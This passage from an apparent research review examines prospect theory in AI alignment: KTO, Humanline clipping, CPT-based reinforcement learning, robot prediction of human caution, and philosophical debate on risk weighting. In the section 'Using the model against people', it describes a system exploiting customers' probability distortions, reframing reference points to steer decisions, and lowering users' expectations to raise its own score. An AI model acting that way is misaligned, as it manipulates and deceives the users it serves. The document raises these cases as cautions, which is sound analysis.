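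| Label | Outcome r | Distance from reference point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | +10 | 0.27 |
| Good | −8 | −10 | 0.73 |
| Bad | 12 | +10 | 0.73 |
| Bad | −8 | −10 | 0.27 |

The sigmoid is steepest at the reference point. At a distance of 60 nats in either direction, its slope is only 1% of the maximum, so KTO almost ignores replies that far away. This can be useful, because a "good" reply that the model has made very improbable may be mislabelled. But it may also be a difficult example that the model needs to learn from.

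A reference point that moves with the policy can mislead an optimiser, as in the van example, but it serves a purpose here because a crude change that raises the probability of a good reply may also raise the reference point z₀, leaving the loss unchanged. The optimiser treats z₀ as fixed within each update.

### How much of prospect theory is left?

KTO keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity to large gains and losses, but by default it has no loss aversion. The training loss is 0.5 at the reference point, and moving 10 nats in the right or wrong direction changes it by 0.23. Changing λ_D or λ_U does not quite restore loss aversion, because these weights depend on the reply's label rather than on which side of the reference point it falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave a version with weights that depend on the side to future work.

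KTO omits probability weighting because people do not see the full distribution of a language model's outputs. Lepel and Barakat argue that this omission limits the method's power. KTO also differs from the CPT objectives in earlier sections because it averages over a fixed set of labelled replies, not over the replies that the model would produce. It is closer to supervised learning with an S-shaped loss than to maximising the CPT value of a policy's return.

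Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts separately by training a model derived from Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH).

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
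| KTO, DPO's value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, bad replies count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good replies count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The moving reference point and the S shape both helped. Doubling the relative weight of bad replies, the nearest equivalent here to the usual loss aversion of about 2, lowered the BBH score by 22 points but slightly improved the score on a programming test. As a rule of thumb, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good replies between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. For tasks such as avoiding toxic text, where preventing bad replies matters more, they suggest giving the bad replies more total weight.

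### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a wider family of "human-aware losses". A loss belongs to the family if it is the average over the feedback data of

a · v(r − average r under Q), plus a constant.

Here v is a function that never decreases, a is a nonzero coefficient, and Q is a distribution of replies that supplies the reference point. The log ratio r may be rescaled. a and v can vary between examples but must not depend on either model, although Q may depend on them. Whenever the trained and reference models are identical, every r is zero, so the loss must equal the same constant.

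DPO belongs to the family, with the rejected reply as its reference point and ln σ as its value function. This curve is loss-averse, unlike KTO's default. A gain of 2 on its scale adds 0.57, while a loss of 2 subtracts 1.43. PPO, which limits how far a policy can change in one update, also belongs to the family. To prove this, Ethayarajh and colleagues construct a mixture of the old and new policies for which the average r is exactly zero.

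The definition of a human-aware loss doesn't require loss aversion, an S-shaped curve or probability weighting. A linear value function satisfies it, so the linear version of KTO, which scored 6.1 on BBH, is also a human-aware loss. Being a human-aware loss therefore cannot by itself explain why a method works.

An experiment on Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama models (7 to 30 billion) compared two human-aware methods, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that were not human-aware. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Because there were only two methods of each kind, other differences between them could explain the result. The simplified PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, even though its only rewards were +1 and −1. This led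 Ethayarajh and colleagues to try training on good-or-bad labels.

### KTO against DPO

In the main comparison, GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's replies were better than the example replies in the SFT data. After SFT, KTO was about as good as DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two did not differ significantly on Pythia. Models trained with DPO but not SFT tended to produce long, rambling replies.

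KTO also worked with very unbalanced data. It still outperformed DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good replies and raised the weight of the rest.

Human judges favoured KTO over DPO more clearly than GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred KTO's reply to the example reply 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. In a similar test, GPT-4 preferred KTO's reply 65.2% of the time and DPO's 60.0% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

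One proposed explanation is that the two methods handle contradictory feedback differently. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. With β = 0.1, fully trained DPO multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, and then stops. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as probable as A, the trained model will still favour B. KTO with equal weights raises the odds of A at every update. This difference could matter with noisy data, but the effect would be the same if a machine had produced the labels, so it is not evidence that KTO models human values correctly.

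### From probability weighting to clipping

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, an account of how people perceive probabilities. Offline training uses a fixed set of replies, while online training repeatedly samples new replies from the model and scores them. Online training usually gives better results but is much slower. *Humanline* proposes that online training works better partly because its samples more closely match how people perceive the model's probabilities.

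They also connect human perception with clipping, a feature of PPO and of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several replies to a prompt and gives each an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For each token, it computes the ratio of the current model's probability to that of the model that produced the reply. Clipping removes any further benefit from raising this ratio above 1 + ε if the reply was better than average, or from lowering it below 1 − ε if the reply was worse (1.2 and 0.8 when ε = 0.2).

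The argument has five steps:

1. The outcome of a reply is the log ratio from KTO. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of these outcomes as they do with money gambles.
2. If felt value never exceeds V in size, training on samples from a distribution Q instead of the perceived distribution changes the expected felt value by at most V√(2K), where K is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Sampling by perceived probability would therefore be a safe way to maximise felt value.
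3. A long reply has a tiny probability p. If replies with more extreme outcomes have a negligible total probability, its decision weight is about p^γ. This is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each raised to the power γ.
4. A method called rejection sampling can then select tokens one at a time. It draws a token from the reference model and rejects it if the ratio is below MB. Here M is the largest possible ratio, and B is a random number between 0 and 1 with a Beta(γ, 1) distribution. If M = 2 and γ = 0.61, a token with a ratio of 1 survives 66% of the time, compared with 50% if γ = 1.
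5. Liu and colleagues add a second test for the reversed ratio and allow other Beta distributions. When both parameters of a Beta distribution grow without limit, B settles at a fixed number. The two tests can then keep exactly the tokens with ratios between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Clipping is in this sense a special case of their sampling rule. PPO and GRPO clip in only one direction for each reply, so the match covers only the clipped part of their objectives. The last step also removes the connection to human perception. A fixed threshold requires B to have a standard deviation of zero, which no human value of γ produces. With γ = 0.61, B has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Liu and colleagues have shown that a flexible family of rules includes clipping, which is a much weaker result than deriving clipping from the human weighting function.

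The fourth step also contains an error. Suppose the trained and reference models are identical and give two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Raising these to the power 0.61 and rescaling them gives perceived probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21. But both tokens have a ratio of 1, so the rule rejects them equally often and the surviving tokens stay in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. The rule also raises the reference model's probability to the power γ, although the tokens come from the undistorted reference model.

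The third step fails for most replies. A reply drawn from the model is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of outcomes, so only about 2% of replies are in the top or bottom 1%. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that almost all possible texts are nonsense and only a small minority are worth training towards or away from. But ignoring rank brings back the fault of the 1979 theory: the weights of a million equally probable replies would add up to about 219.

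Liu and colleagues rely on an illustration with example curves for their claim that online samples are closer to human perception. The bound in the second step does not show this.

### Two changes to training

The practical method makes two changes that work with DPO, KTO or GRPO:

1. **Syncing.** Every k updates, the program copies the trained model's weights into the reference model just before changing the trained model. If k is 1, the reference model is always one update behind.
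2. **Clipping.** Before computing the loss, the program limits every token's ratio to a range. Tokens outside the range no longer affect the update. For instruction-following, the best range was 0.22 to 4.48.

Neither change uses the weighting function or γ. Liu and colleagues allow an asymmetric range, but the range that worked best is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since 0.22 is about 1/4.48. Syncing, which updates the standard of comparison, accounts for most of the improvement. Clipping, which is meant to represent distorted probabilities, was still necessary to match online training.

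### Instruction-following

Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of instructions, using a reward model to score the replies. For the final test, GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives each model's win rate, corrected for length because language models used as judges tend to favour longer replies.

| Training | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
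|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4 | 18.1 | 15.5 |
| Offline with Humanline | 22.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Online | 22.5 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Online with Humanline | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.1 |

Models trained online scored 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as models trained offline, and Humanline closed the gap for all three methods. With GRPO, Humanline took about twice as long as ordinary offline training but less than a sixth as long as online training.

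Without the length correction, the gap did not always close. KTO's win rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% online, and its replies were 19% shorter than the online model's. DPO closed about 60% of the gap. The online version of GRPO was also weaker than usual, because Liu and colleagues kept only two replies per prompt to make the methods comparable. This made every advantage either +1 or −1, so GRPO could not use the size of the difference in rewards.

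The quality of the offline data mattered as much as the method. In a test with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model, ordinary DPO won 48.6% of comparisons when the training replies came from Llama3-8B and 56.6% when they came from Gemma2-9B. Humanline raised these figures to 56.3% and 67.5%, while online DPO reached 66.5%. Humanline matched online training only with the Gemma2-9B replies, and even then its win rate without the length correction was 61.4%, compared with 74.2% for online DPO.

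### Mathematics

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The online version of GRPO sampled new solutions at every step. Another version sampled 64 times as many solutions every 64 steps, so most came from an outdated model. This version did significantly worse, but with Humanline it caught up within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, the Humanline version and the online version both solved 59.3% of the test problems.

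The total number of solutions was the same in all versions. The saving comes from running sampling, scoring and training at the same time. The method also needed a different sync interval here, because training collapsed when syncing at every step but worked when syncing every 12 to 24 steps.

The psychological explanation does not easily account for this success, because how people perceive probability does not affect whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning is still expressed in language, which is a human abstraction. But a more direct explanation would be that the method keeps updates stable when the data are out of date.

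### Other explanations of clipping

The developers of PPO introduced clipping to stabilise training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Later work on training with delayed data also interprets the probability ratio practically. *COPC* (2026) describes it as a measure of the mismatch between the current model and the one that generated the data. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses the ratio to correct for tokens that come from an older model. If the same ratio also limits updates, the delay alone can trigger clipping at many tokens and slow training, so the method separates the two functions.

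These accounts may also explain why syncing helps. If the reference model stays close to the trained one, the ratios stay close to 1 and each update is limited relative to a recent model. Liu and colleagues regard their account as complementary to these explanations. Researchers could separate them by measuring how particular people judge the probabilities of a model's replies and testing whether the best clipping range changes accordingly. Liu and colleagues' experiments did not measure anyone's perception.

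One claim of industrial use is also only partly supported. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a combination of online and Humanline alignment. The developers' technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a similar method, in which training ignores tokens whose ratios fall outside a fixed range. But the report says this is meant to prevent instability when the models diverge too far, and compares the method to an earlier technique called IcePop. It cites neither *Humanline* nor prospect theory. GLM-5 shows that similar clipping can work in a model with 744 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that human perception explains why the clipping works.

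### Is a log ratio a payoff?

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the outcome was money that the subject might win or lose, whereas in KTO and Humanline it is a change in a reply's probability. The reader never sees this change, and it does not make the reply any better or worse for them.

Ethayarajh and colleagues justify using the log ratio in place of a reward with a result from RLHF. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, β times the log ratio equals the reward minus a constant for each prompt. But at the start of KTO training, the trained model and the reference model are usually identical, so every reply has an outcome of zero, however good or bad it is. The constant also matters in prospect theory, because subtracting it can turn a gain into a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves prove that such a shift can change the felt values without changing people's preferences between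 replies.

In the Chicago Booth article, Ethayarajh replies that one can think of information gained instead of money gained. This makes the analogy consistent but does not test it. The KTO paper acknowledges that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. Liu and colleagues also accept that the shape of the probability distortion may not carry over. They use it because measuring human perception over so many possible outputs is impractical and their main aim is better training. The researchers in the Chicago Booth article present their theory as only one possible explanation.

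### KTO since 2024

In *Humanline*, KTO scored slightly lower than DPO offline and 2.5 points lower online, so its earlier advantage over DPO was not repeated. The standard errors reported for similar DPO runs were about 1.4 points, so these differences do not establish that DPO is better, but they give no reason to prefer KTO when paired preferences are available.

Researchers still use KTO because its data requirements are simple. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) evaluates it alongside DPO and ORPO, a method that needs no reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) distinguishes KTO by its use of good-or-bad labels. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts human-aware losses to control tasks with safety requirements.

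### Towards the full CPT value

No published work appears to have trained a language model on the full CPT value of its reward. The closest is *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to follow several instructions at once, such as using a given format and avoiding certain words. The reward was the fraction of instructions that the reply satisfied, which a program could check. Unlike KTO's log ratio, this reward measures how good the reply is.

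One method passes GRPO's advantages through an S-shaped curve, 1.25 tanh(0.8A) for positive advantages and 2 tanh(0.8A) for negative ones. A negative advantage therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a positive one of the same size. With GRPO's usual advantage, the reference point is the average reward of the replies to the same prompt. The method does not use probability weighting.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tested this change alone on two models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, using three benchmarks and groups of four or eight replies. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, the model followed every instruction on a larger share of prompts than with ordinary GRPO. The differences ranged from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.4 and averaged a gain of 1.2. These comparisons do not separate the effect of loss aversion from that of the curve's cap on large advantages, which could help by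 making training more stable.

Probability weighting would be easy to implement in GRPO, which already samples a group of replies. A program could sort their rewards and replace the advantages with the multipliers from Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient. With only eight replies, however, the estimated probabilities would be very rough. Lepel and Barakat suggest designing an initial reward with CPT and then refining it with human feedback.

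Whether this would change the model's behaviour depends on the reward. If a reply to a given prompt can only be right or wrong, the CPT value rises with the probability of a right answer, so the best policy for that prompt is the same as for average reward. The distortion could still change how much training focuses on each prompt. It could change which reply is best only when rewards have at least three levels, as when the model can choose between a safe, moderately useful answer and a risky one that might be excellent or harmful.

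## Whether a system should share human distortions of risk

A designer can use CPT in three ways. A robot can use it to predict what the people around it will do. A system that works for someone can use it to rank uncertain outcomes as that person would. A designer can also train a system on CPT in the belief that human attitudes to risk would make the system itself behave better. Evidence that CPT describes human choices supports the first use directly, but the other two each need a further argument.

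### Robots that expect people to be cautious

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared two models a robot could use to predict what a human partner will do. The usual "noisy rational" model assumes people mostly choose the option with the highest average reward and sometimes make mistakes. The alternative replaces the average with a CPT value whose parameters the robot learns from people's choices.

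In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late, for which they would be fined. Even when the light turned red only 5% of the time, so that accelerating was cheaper on average, most of them chose to stop. With CPT's standard parameters, a 5% chance of losing $500 is as bad as a certain loss of about $41, although its average cost is $25. CPT can therefore explain their caution if the fine was between these two amounts.

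The next task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people in a second online survey preferred the stable tower. Ten people then worked with the real arm, and they built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy rational model predicted that they would build the unstable one, so the arm often reached for the cup they wanted. When the arm used the CPT model, they finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the work as more efficient, though their preference for the CPT robot fell just short of statistical significance.

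The tower result does not support the standard parameters, which give the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The robot predicted the right choice because it had fitted its own parameters. (With the standard weighting function, any exponent below about 0.81 gives the stable tower the higher value.) The accuracy comparison also gave CPT an advantage. With two options, the noisy rational model can never give the option with the lower average reward a probability above 50%, so it cannot match a majority that prefers that option. The CPT model has enough parameters to match almost any split, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same choices they had used for fitting. The test with the real arm is better evidence because the predictions affected how well the work went, but the researchers recorded only one final trial per person with each model.

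A robot can predict people's caution without being cautious itself. Kwon and colleagues stress that they aimed to understand careful people, not to make the robot always avoid risk.

### Using the model against people

A seller can use the same model to exploit a customer. With the standard parameters, someone would pay up to about $6.20 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $400, and up to about $10.20 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $400. A system using the model could sell the same customer both contracts for a total of about $16, though each costs the seller only $4 on average.

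It could also change the reference point through its wording. The delivery van's owner prefers the ring road when he or she measures gains and losses from zero, and the tunnel when measuring them from $100. An adviser who wanted the owner to take the tunnel would only have to describe $100 as the normal result.

Even a system meant to serve its user could have an incentive to lower the user's expectations. If the objective uses whatever the user currently expects as the reference point, the same result scores higher when the user expects less, so the system can raise its score without improving the result. A reference point that the system cannot influence removes this incentive.

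### From what people choose to what is good for them

The case for training a system on its users' CPT value runs as follows:

1. The system should produce the results that the people it affects find most satisfying.
2. CPT describes how satisfying people find uncertain results.
3. The system should therefore maximise the CPT value.

Lepel and Barakat call CPT a descriptive model of behaviour, but they quickly adopt it as an objective, aiming to align a system with people's preferences by maximising CPT value.

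A system can reasonably share a person's distortions of risk when it handles a parcel or an investment that concerns only its owner. The case is weaker when other people share the risk, since a passenger's taste for long shots does not justify a gamble that endangers a pedestrian.

The second premise depends on what "satisfying" means. Tversky and Kahneman fitted CPT to choices, which reveal what people want or expect to enjoy, but not how they feel afterwards. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a research review, reports that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strongly they will react. That alone would not undermine loss aversion, because people might overestimate their reactions to gains and losses equally.

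*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* compared how people expected to feel about gambling losses with how they felt after losing. In two studies, people predicted that losing would affect them more than winning the same amount, but actual losses affected them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would rationalise a loss and overestimated how much they would dwell on it.

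If this holds generally, a loss-averse system gives up real gains to spare its users pain they would hardly feel. For example, lowering λ from 2.25 to 1 raises the sure gain worth as much as the van's third route from $12.60 to about $28.90. But some losses, such as losing the rent money, may be much harder to rationalise than losing a bet in a laboratory. When a loss does hurt more than an equal gain pleases, the extra pain is part of the outcome, and expected utility can include it. The designer would then have a reason to use CPT's value function, but not its probability weighting.

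Probability weighting is harder to defend as a measure of experience. A late parcel is equally late whether the chance of delay was 1% or 5%. People do feel hope and dread beforehand, but nobody derived the weighting function from measurements of those feelings. If people overweight a 1% chance because they misjudge how likely it is, a system with accurate figures should use them rather than copy the mistake.

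However, misjudging probabilities cannot be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman's subjects saw the exact probabilities on the screen. Some people may care about the best and worst outcomes enough to give them more weight than they have in an expected-value calculation, and philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable.

### A defence of weighting by rank

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* classes prospect theory as an attempt to describe choices, not to justify them. It also shows why someone might want to go beyond expected utility, using an example in which two people prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but does not want to risk having none. Expected utility has to represent both with a utility function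 that flattens after the first cup, although only one of them values the second cup less.

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) proposes keeping the two reasons apart. Her "risk-weighted expected utility" uses a utility function to measure how good each outcome is and a separate function, r, to measure how much the person cares about the better part of the distribution. Together they give Quiggin's rank-dependent formula, with r as the weighting function, but Buchak offers it as a theory of rational choice.

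In Buchak's example, a start-up job has utility 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.29 and 7 with probability 0.01. A dull but stable job has utility 4 for certain. The last row adds Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains.

| Risk function | Start-up | Stable job |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 4.01 | 4 |
| p² | 3.10 | 4 |
| √p | 4.88 | 4 |
| Tversky–Kahneman (0.61) | 3.51 | 4 |

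On this view, all four people may be rational. They agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but differ in how much they care about a guaranteed minimum.

Some evidence suggests that people endorse such weighting on reflection. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak, 2017) describes a 1968 study by MacCrimmon in which people chose between the gambles in the Allais problem and then judged two prepared arguments, one for the common Allais pattern of choices and one for expected utility. In the first experiment, 40% showed the Allais pattern, but 80% thought the argument for it more logical. In the second, which described the options more qualitatively, that argument persuaded only 50%. Other studies found that people keep their Allais choices after hearing the case against them, but tend to give up circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

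People whose choices fit weighting by rank can have other reasons for them. In a 2003 study by Oliver that used health outcomes, 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern, and seven of these explained both choices. Of those seven, two gave reasons that fit weighting by rank, two gave other reasons, and three gave a mixture.

Buchak's defence covers only part of CPT. Her theory has no reference point, and she agrees with her critic James Joyce that it is irrational to overvalue losses from a perceived status quo. Her argument about the Allais choices supports a weighting function such as p², which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Her theory permits CPT's inverse-S curve, but caring about guaranteed minimums is no reason to overweight jackpots. Loss aversion may be defensible if losses really hurt more, and pessimistic weighting may be defensible if people endorse it on reflection, but neither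 argument justifies all of CPT.

### Independence and exploitation

The main objection to rank-dependent weighting is that it violates the independence axiom and the closely related sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options have the same result whenever some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it doesn't happen. In the Allais choices, the two options give the same prize on 89 of every 100 tickets, yet changing that shared prize from $1 million to nothing reverses most people's preference. Critics see no reason why a prize that is the same whichever option is chosen should matter. Buchak answers that it can matter because it determines whether one of the options guarantees a good minimum.

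Breaking the principle can cost money. Suppose someone has the risk function p² and values each dollar equally. Option A pays $100 for certain. Option B is a random draw from 100 tickets, of which 89 pay $100.50, ten pay $200 and one pays nothing. B is worth $99.50 to this person, who therefore picks A.

A bookmaker now reveals whether the winning ticket is among the 89. If it is, B pays $100.50 for certain. If it is not, B offers a 10 in 11 chance of $200, which is worth about $165. Either way B is now better, and the person will pay 25 cents to switch. The person ends up with B minus 25 cents, but could have had B for nothing at the start. Someone who saw this coming would instead pay up to 50 cents not to hear the news. (The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the refusal of free information among the standard objections to such theories.)

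Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, explains that naive planners can be tricked into paying to switch plans, and sophisticated planners into paying to avoid information. Committed planners are safe from both tricks, and so is a system that follows a fixed trained policy. Briggs sees drawbacks on both sides, and suggests that Buchak's theory may count too many choices as rational.

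Several bets offered separately can cause a similar problem. In an example from Joyce, Jacob also has the risk function p². One bookmaker offers to sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 with probability 0.3. Another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Considering each offer alone, Jacob values the bet at 9 cents and would want at least 51 cents to sell it, so he refuses both and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak replies that Jacob should consider the offers together, in which case he accepts both. If he does not know that the second offer is coming, missing the profit is not irrational. This gives a designer a reason to apply the distortion to the combined result instead of to each transaction.

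Another objection, which does not involve bookmakers, is that anyone who departs from expected utility has preferences that do not match their own estimates of what the options are worth (*Buchak on risk and rationality III*, 2014). In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects this and maintains that risk-weighted choosers are rational.

### Many decisions, and rewards that stand for something else

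Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that if rational people judge whole courses of action rather than single decisions, Buchak's theory recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory.

With the risk function p², a gamble's value is the average of the lower result from two independent tries. An even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 averages $50 but is worth −$25. Taken together, a hundred such independent bets average $5,000 and are worth about $4,150. Ten thousand average $500,000 and are worth about $491,500, less than 2% below the average. The distortion therefore hardly matters for a fleet of vans making thousands of independent deliveries. It still matters for a few large risks, or for a software fault that could stop every van on the same day.

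Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that a money prize is itself a gamble, since nobody knows how much good a million dollars will do them. When they replaced each prize in the Allais choices with a spread of possible benefits, Buchak's theory stopped producing the usual preferences unless the spread was so small that the person was almost certain life would be better with the million. Buchak answers that the spread should be lopsided, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. With that change, the theory again fits the usual choices under less extreme assumptions.

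In training, a reward for delivering a parcel stands for uncertain later consequences, such as whether the customer orders again. Replacing those consequences with their average value doesn't change the best choice for a system that maximises the average, but it can for one that distorts probabilities.

### A machine's own attitude to risk

*Deep CPT-RL*, the robot-navigation study, argues for giving machines human attitudes to risk. It calls human handling of risk imperfect, but credits people with taking account of rare, serious events and treating gains and losses differently. It suggests that taking account of such events may prevent catastrophes in unfamiliar settings.

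But CPT overweights rare large gains as well as rare large losses. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a large loss and a 1% chance of a large gain. With the standard parameters, the system is cautious and accepts only if the gain is more than about 1.7 times the loss. If each chance is instead one in a million, the system is reckless and accepts even when the gain is only 72% of the loss. As in the biased-coin gamble, the extra weight on gains outweighs loss aversion at very low probabilities, here below about one in 26,000.

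A system below its reference point also seeks risk. With the standard parameters, it would choose an 80% chance of losing $150 over a certain loss of $100, although the gamble loses $120 on average. A system driving a late van could therefore take a dangerous shortcut if it counted delay as a loss.

A designer who wants only caution can overweight bad outcomes without overweighting good ones, as CVaR and the pessimistic distortion from the Safety Gym experiments do. Neither method has a reference point at which caution turns into risk-seeking.

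### Caution without CPT

A system may not need to distort risk to act cautiously. Yujiao Chen's *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* studies a system that maximises ordinary discounted reward. The system repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky action, and it stops permanently if its resources reach zero.

In one example, the safe action adds 1 unit and the risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 or subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the system chooses the safe one when it is near zero, because one loss would end all future gains. In another, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 or subtracts 50. The risky action is now worse on average, but the system chooses it when it has 16 units or fewer, because the safe action would ruin it at once and a win would delay ruin. It therefore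 avoids risk when its prospects are improving and seeks risk when they are declining, which resembles the human pattern. In all 69 declining set-ups that Chen tested, the system gambled when it was closest to ruin.

The calculation also yields a number like λ. Suppose that the risky action wins or loses equal amounts, wins with probability p, and is the better action on average:

1. Far from ruin, the value of a state falls short of its upper limit by a small amount u.
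2. A win multiplies this shortfall by some factor z below 1, and a loss divides it by z.
3. With discount factor d, the Bellman equation requires d[pz + (1 − p)/z] = 1.
4. A loss lowers the state's value by u(1/z − 1) and a win raises it by u(1 − z). The ratio of the two is 1/z.

For d = 0.95, the ratio is 1.55 at p = 0.55, 2.14 at p = 0.65 and 4.34 at p = 0.8. The second ratio is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but the two describe different behavior. Far from ruin, both changes in value are tiny and the system takes the action with the higher average, while a person with λ = 2.25 would refuse many of the bets the system takes. Chen presents the ratio as a property of the task, not as an explanation of human psychology, and the model has no probability weighting.

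This implies that a designer should include the catastrophe in the simulation and see how a system trained on expected reward behaves before adding any loss aversion by hand. But such a system is cautious only about dangers that its training includes. Chen's learning system took random actions half the time during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Leaving out CPT also does not prevent desperate gambling near the end. If such a gamble could injure other people, the reward has to include that harm.

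### CPT players against reward maximisers

Waldner and colleagues simulated competition between both kinds of system in seven two-player games with two actions per player. One type of player learned to maximise average reward. Two other types represented humans. The first learned average payoffs but used CPT with the standard parameters to pick its actions. The second knew the payoffs in advance and assumed that its opponent would always reply in its own best interest. The simulated humans' reference point followed their own past rewards, their opponent's rewards or the value they expected from the game.

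Neither the CPT learner nor the reward maximiser had a clear overall advantage:

- **Matching pennies**, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ: without memory of earlier rounds, the CPT learner earned more than the reward maximiser. When players remembered two rounds, the CPT learner sometimes chose one action 90% of the time, but rewards stayed almost even.
- **Stag hunt**, in which both players earn most by cooperating: without memory, pairs of reward maximisers settled on the safe choice, which pays 1 each instead of 3. Pairs of CPT learners cooperated under two of the three reference points.
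- **Battle of the sexes**, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes: the CPT learner never did better than a different type of opponent. Under two reference points, it gave way about 90% of the time and otherwise insisted on its preferred action, which earned it almost nothing.
- **Chicken**, in which holding firm pays unless both players do it: without memory, the CPT learner beat the reward maximiser under two reference points. Two players of the third type both held firm and lost 10 each in every round.

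These results do not isolate the effect of CPT. The CPT learner also kept separate estimates for each of its opponent's actions and formed beliefs about what the opponent would do, while the reward maximiser did neither. In several games, CPT rarely changed which action the learner chose, and some of the learner's odd behaviour remains unexplained.

The simulations also had no human players. Waldner and colleagues warn that human biases may create systematic advantages or vulnerabilities, but none of their reward maximisers had a model of its opponent's biases. The even scores are therefore no reassurance about a system that has such a model and uses it to set prices or choose its words.
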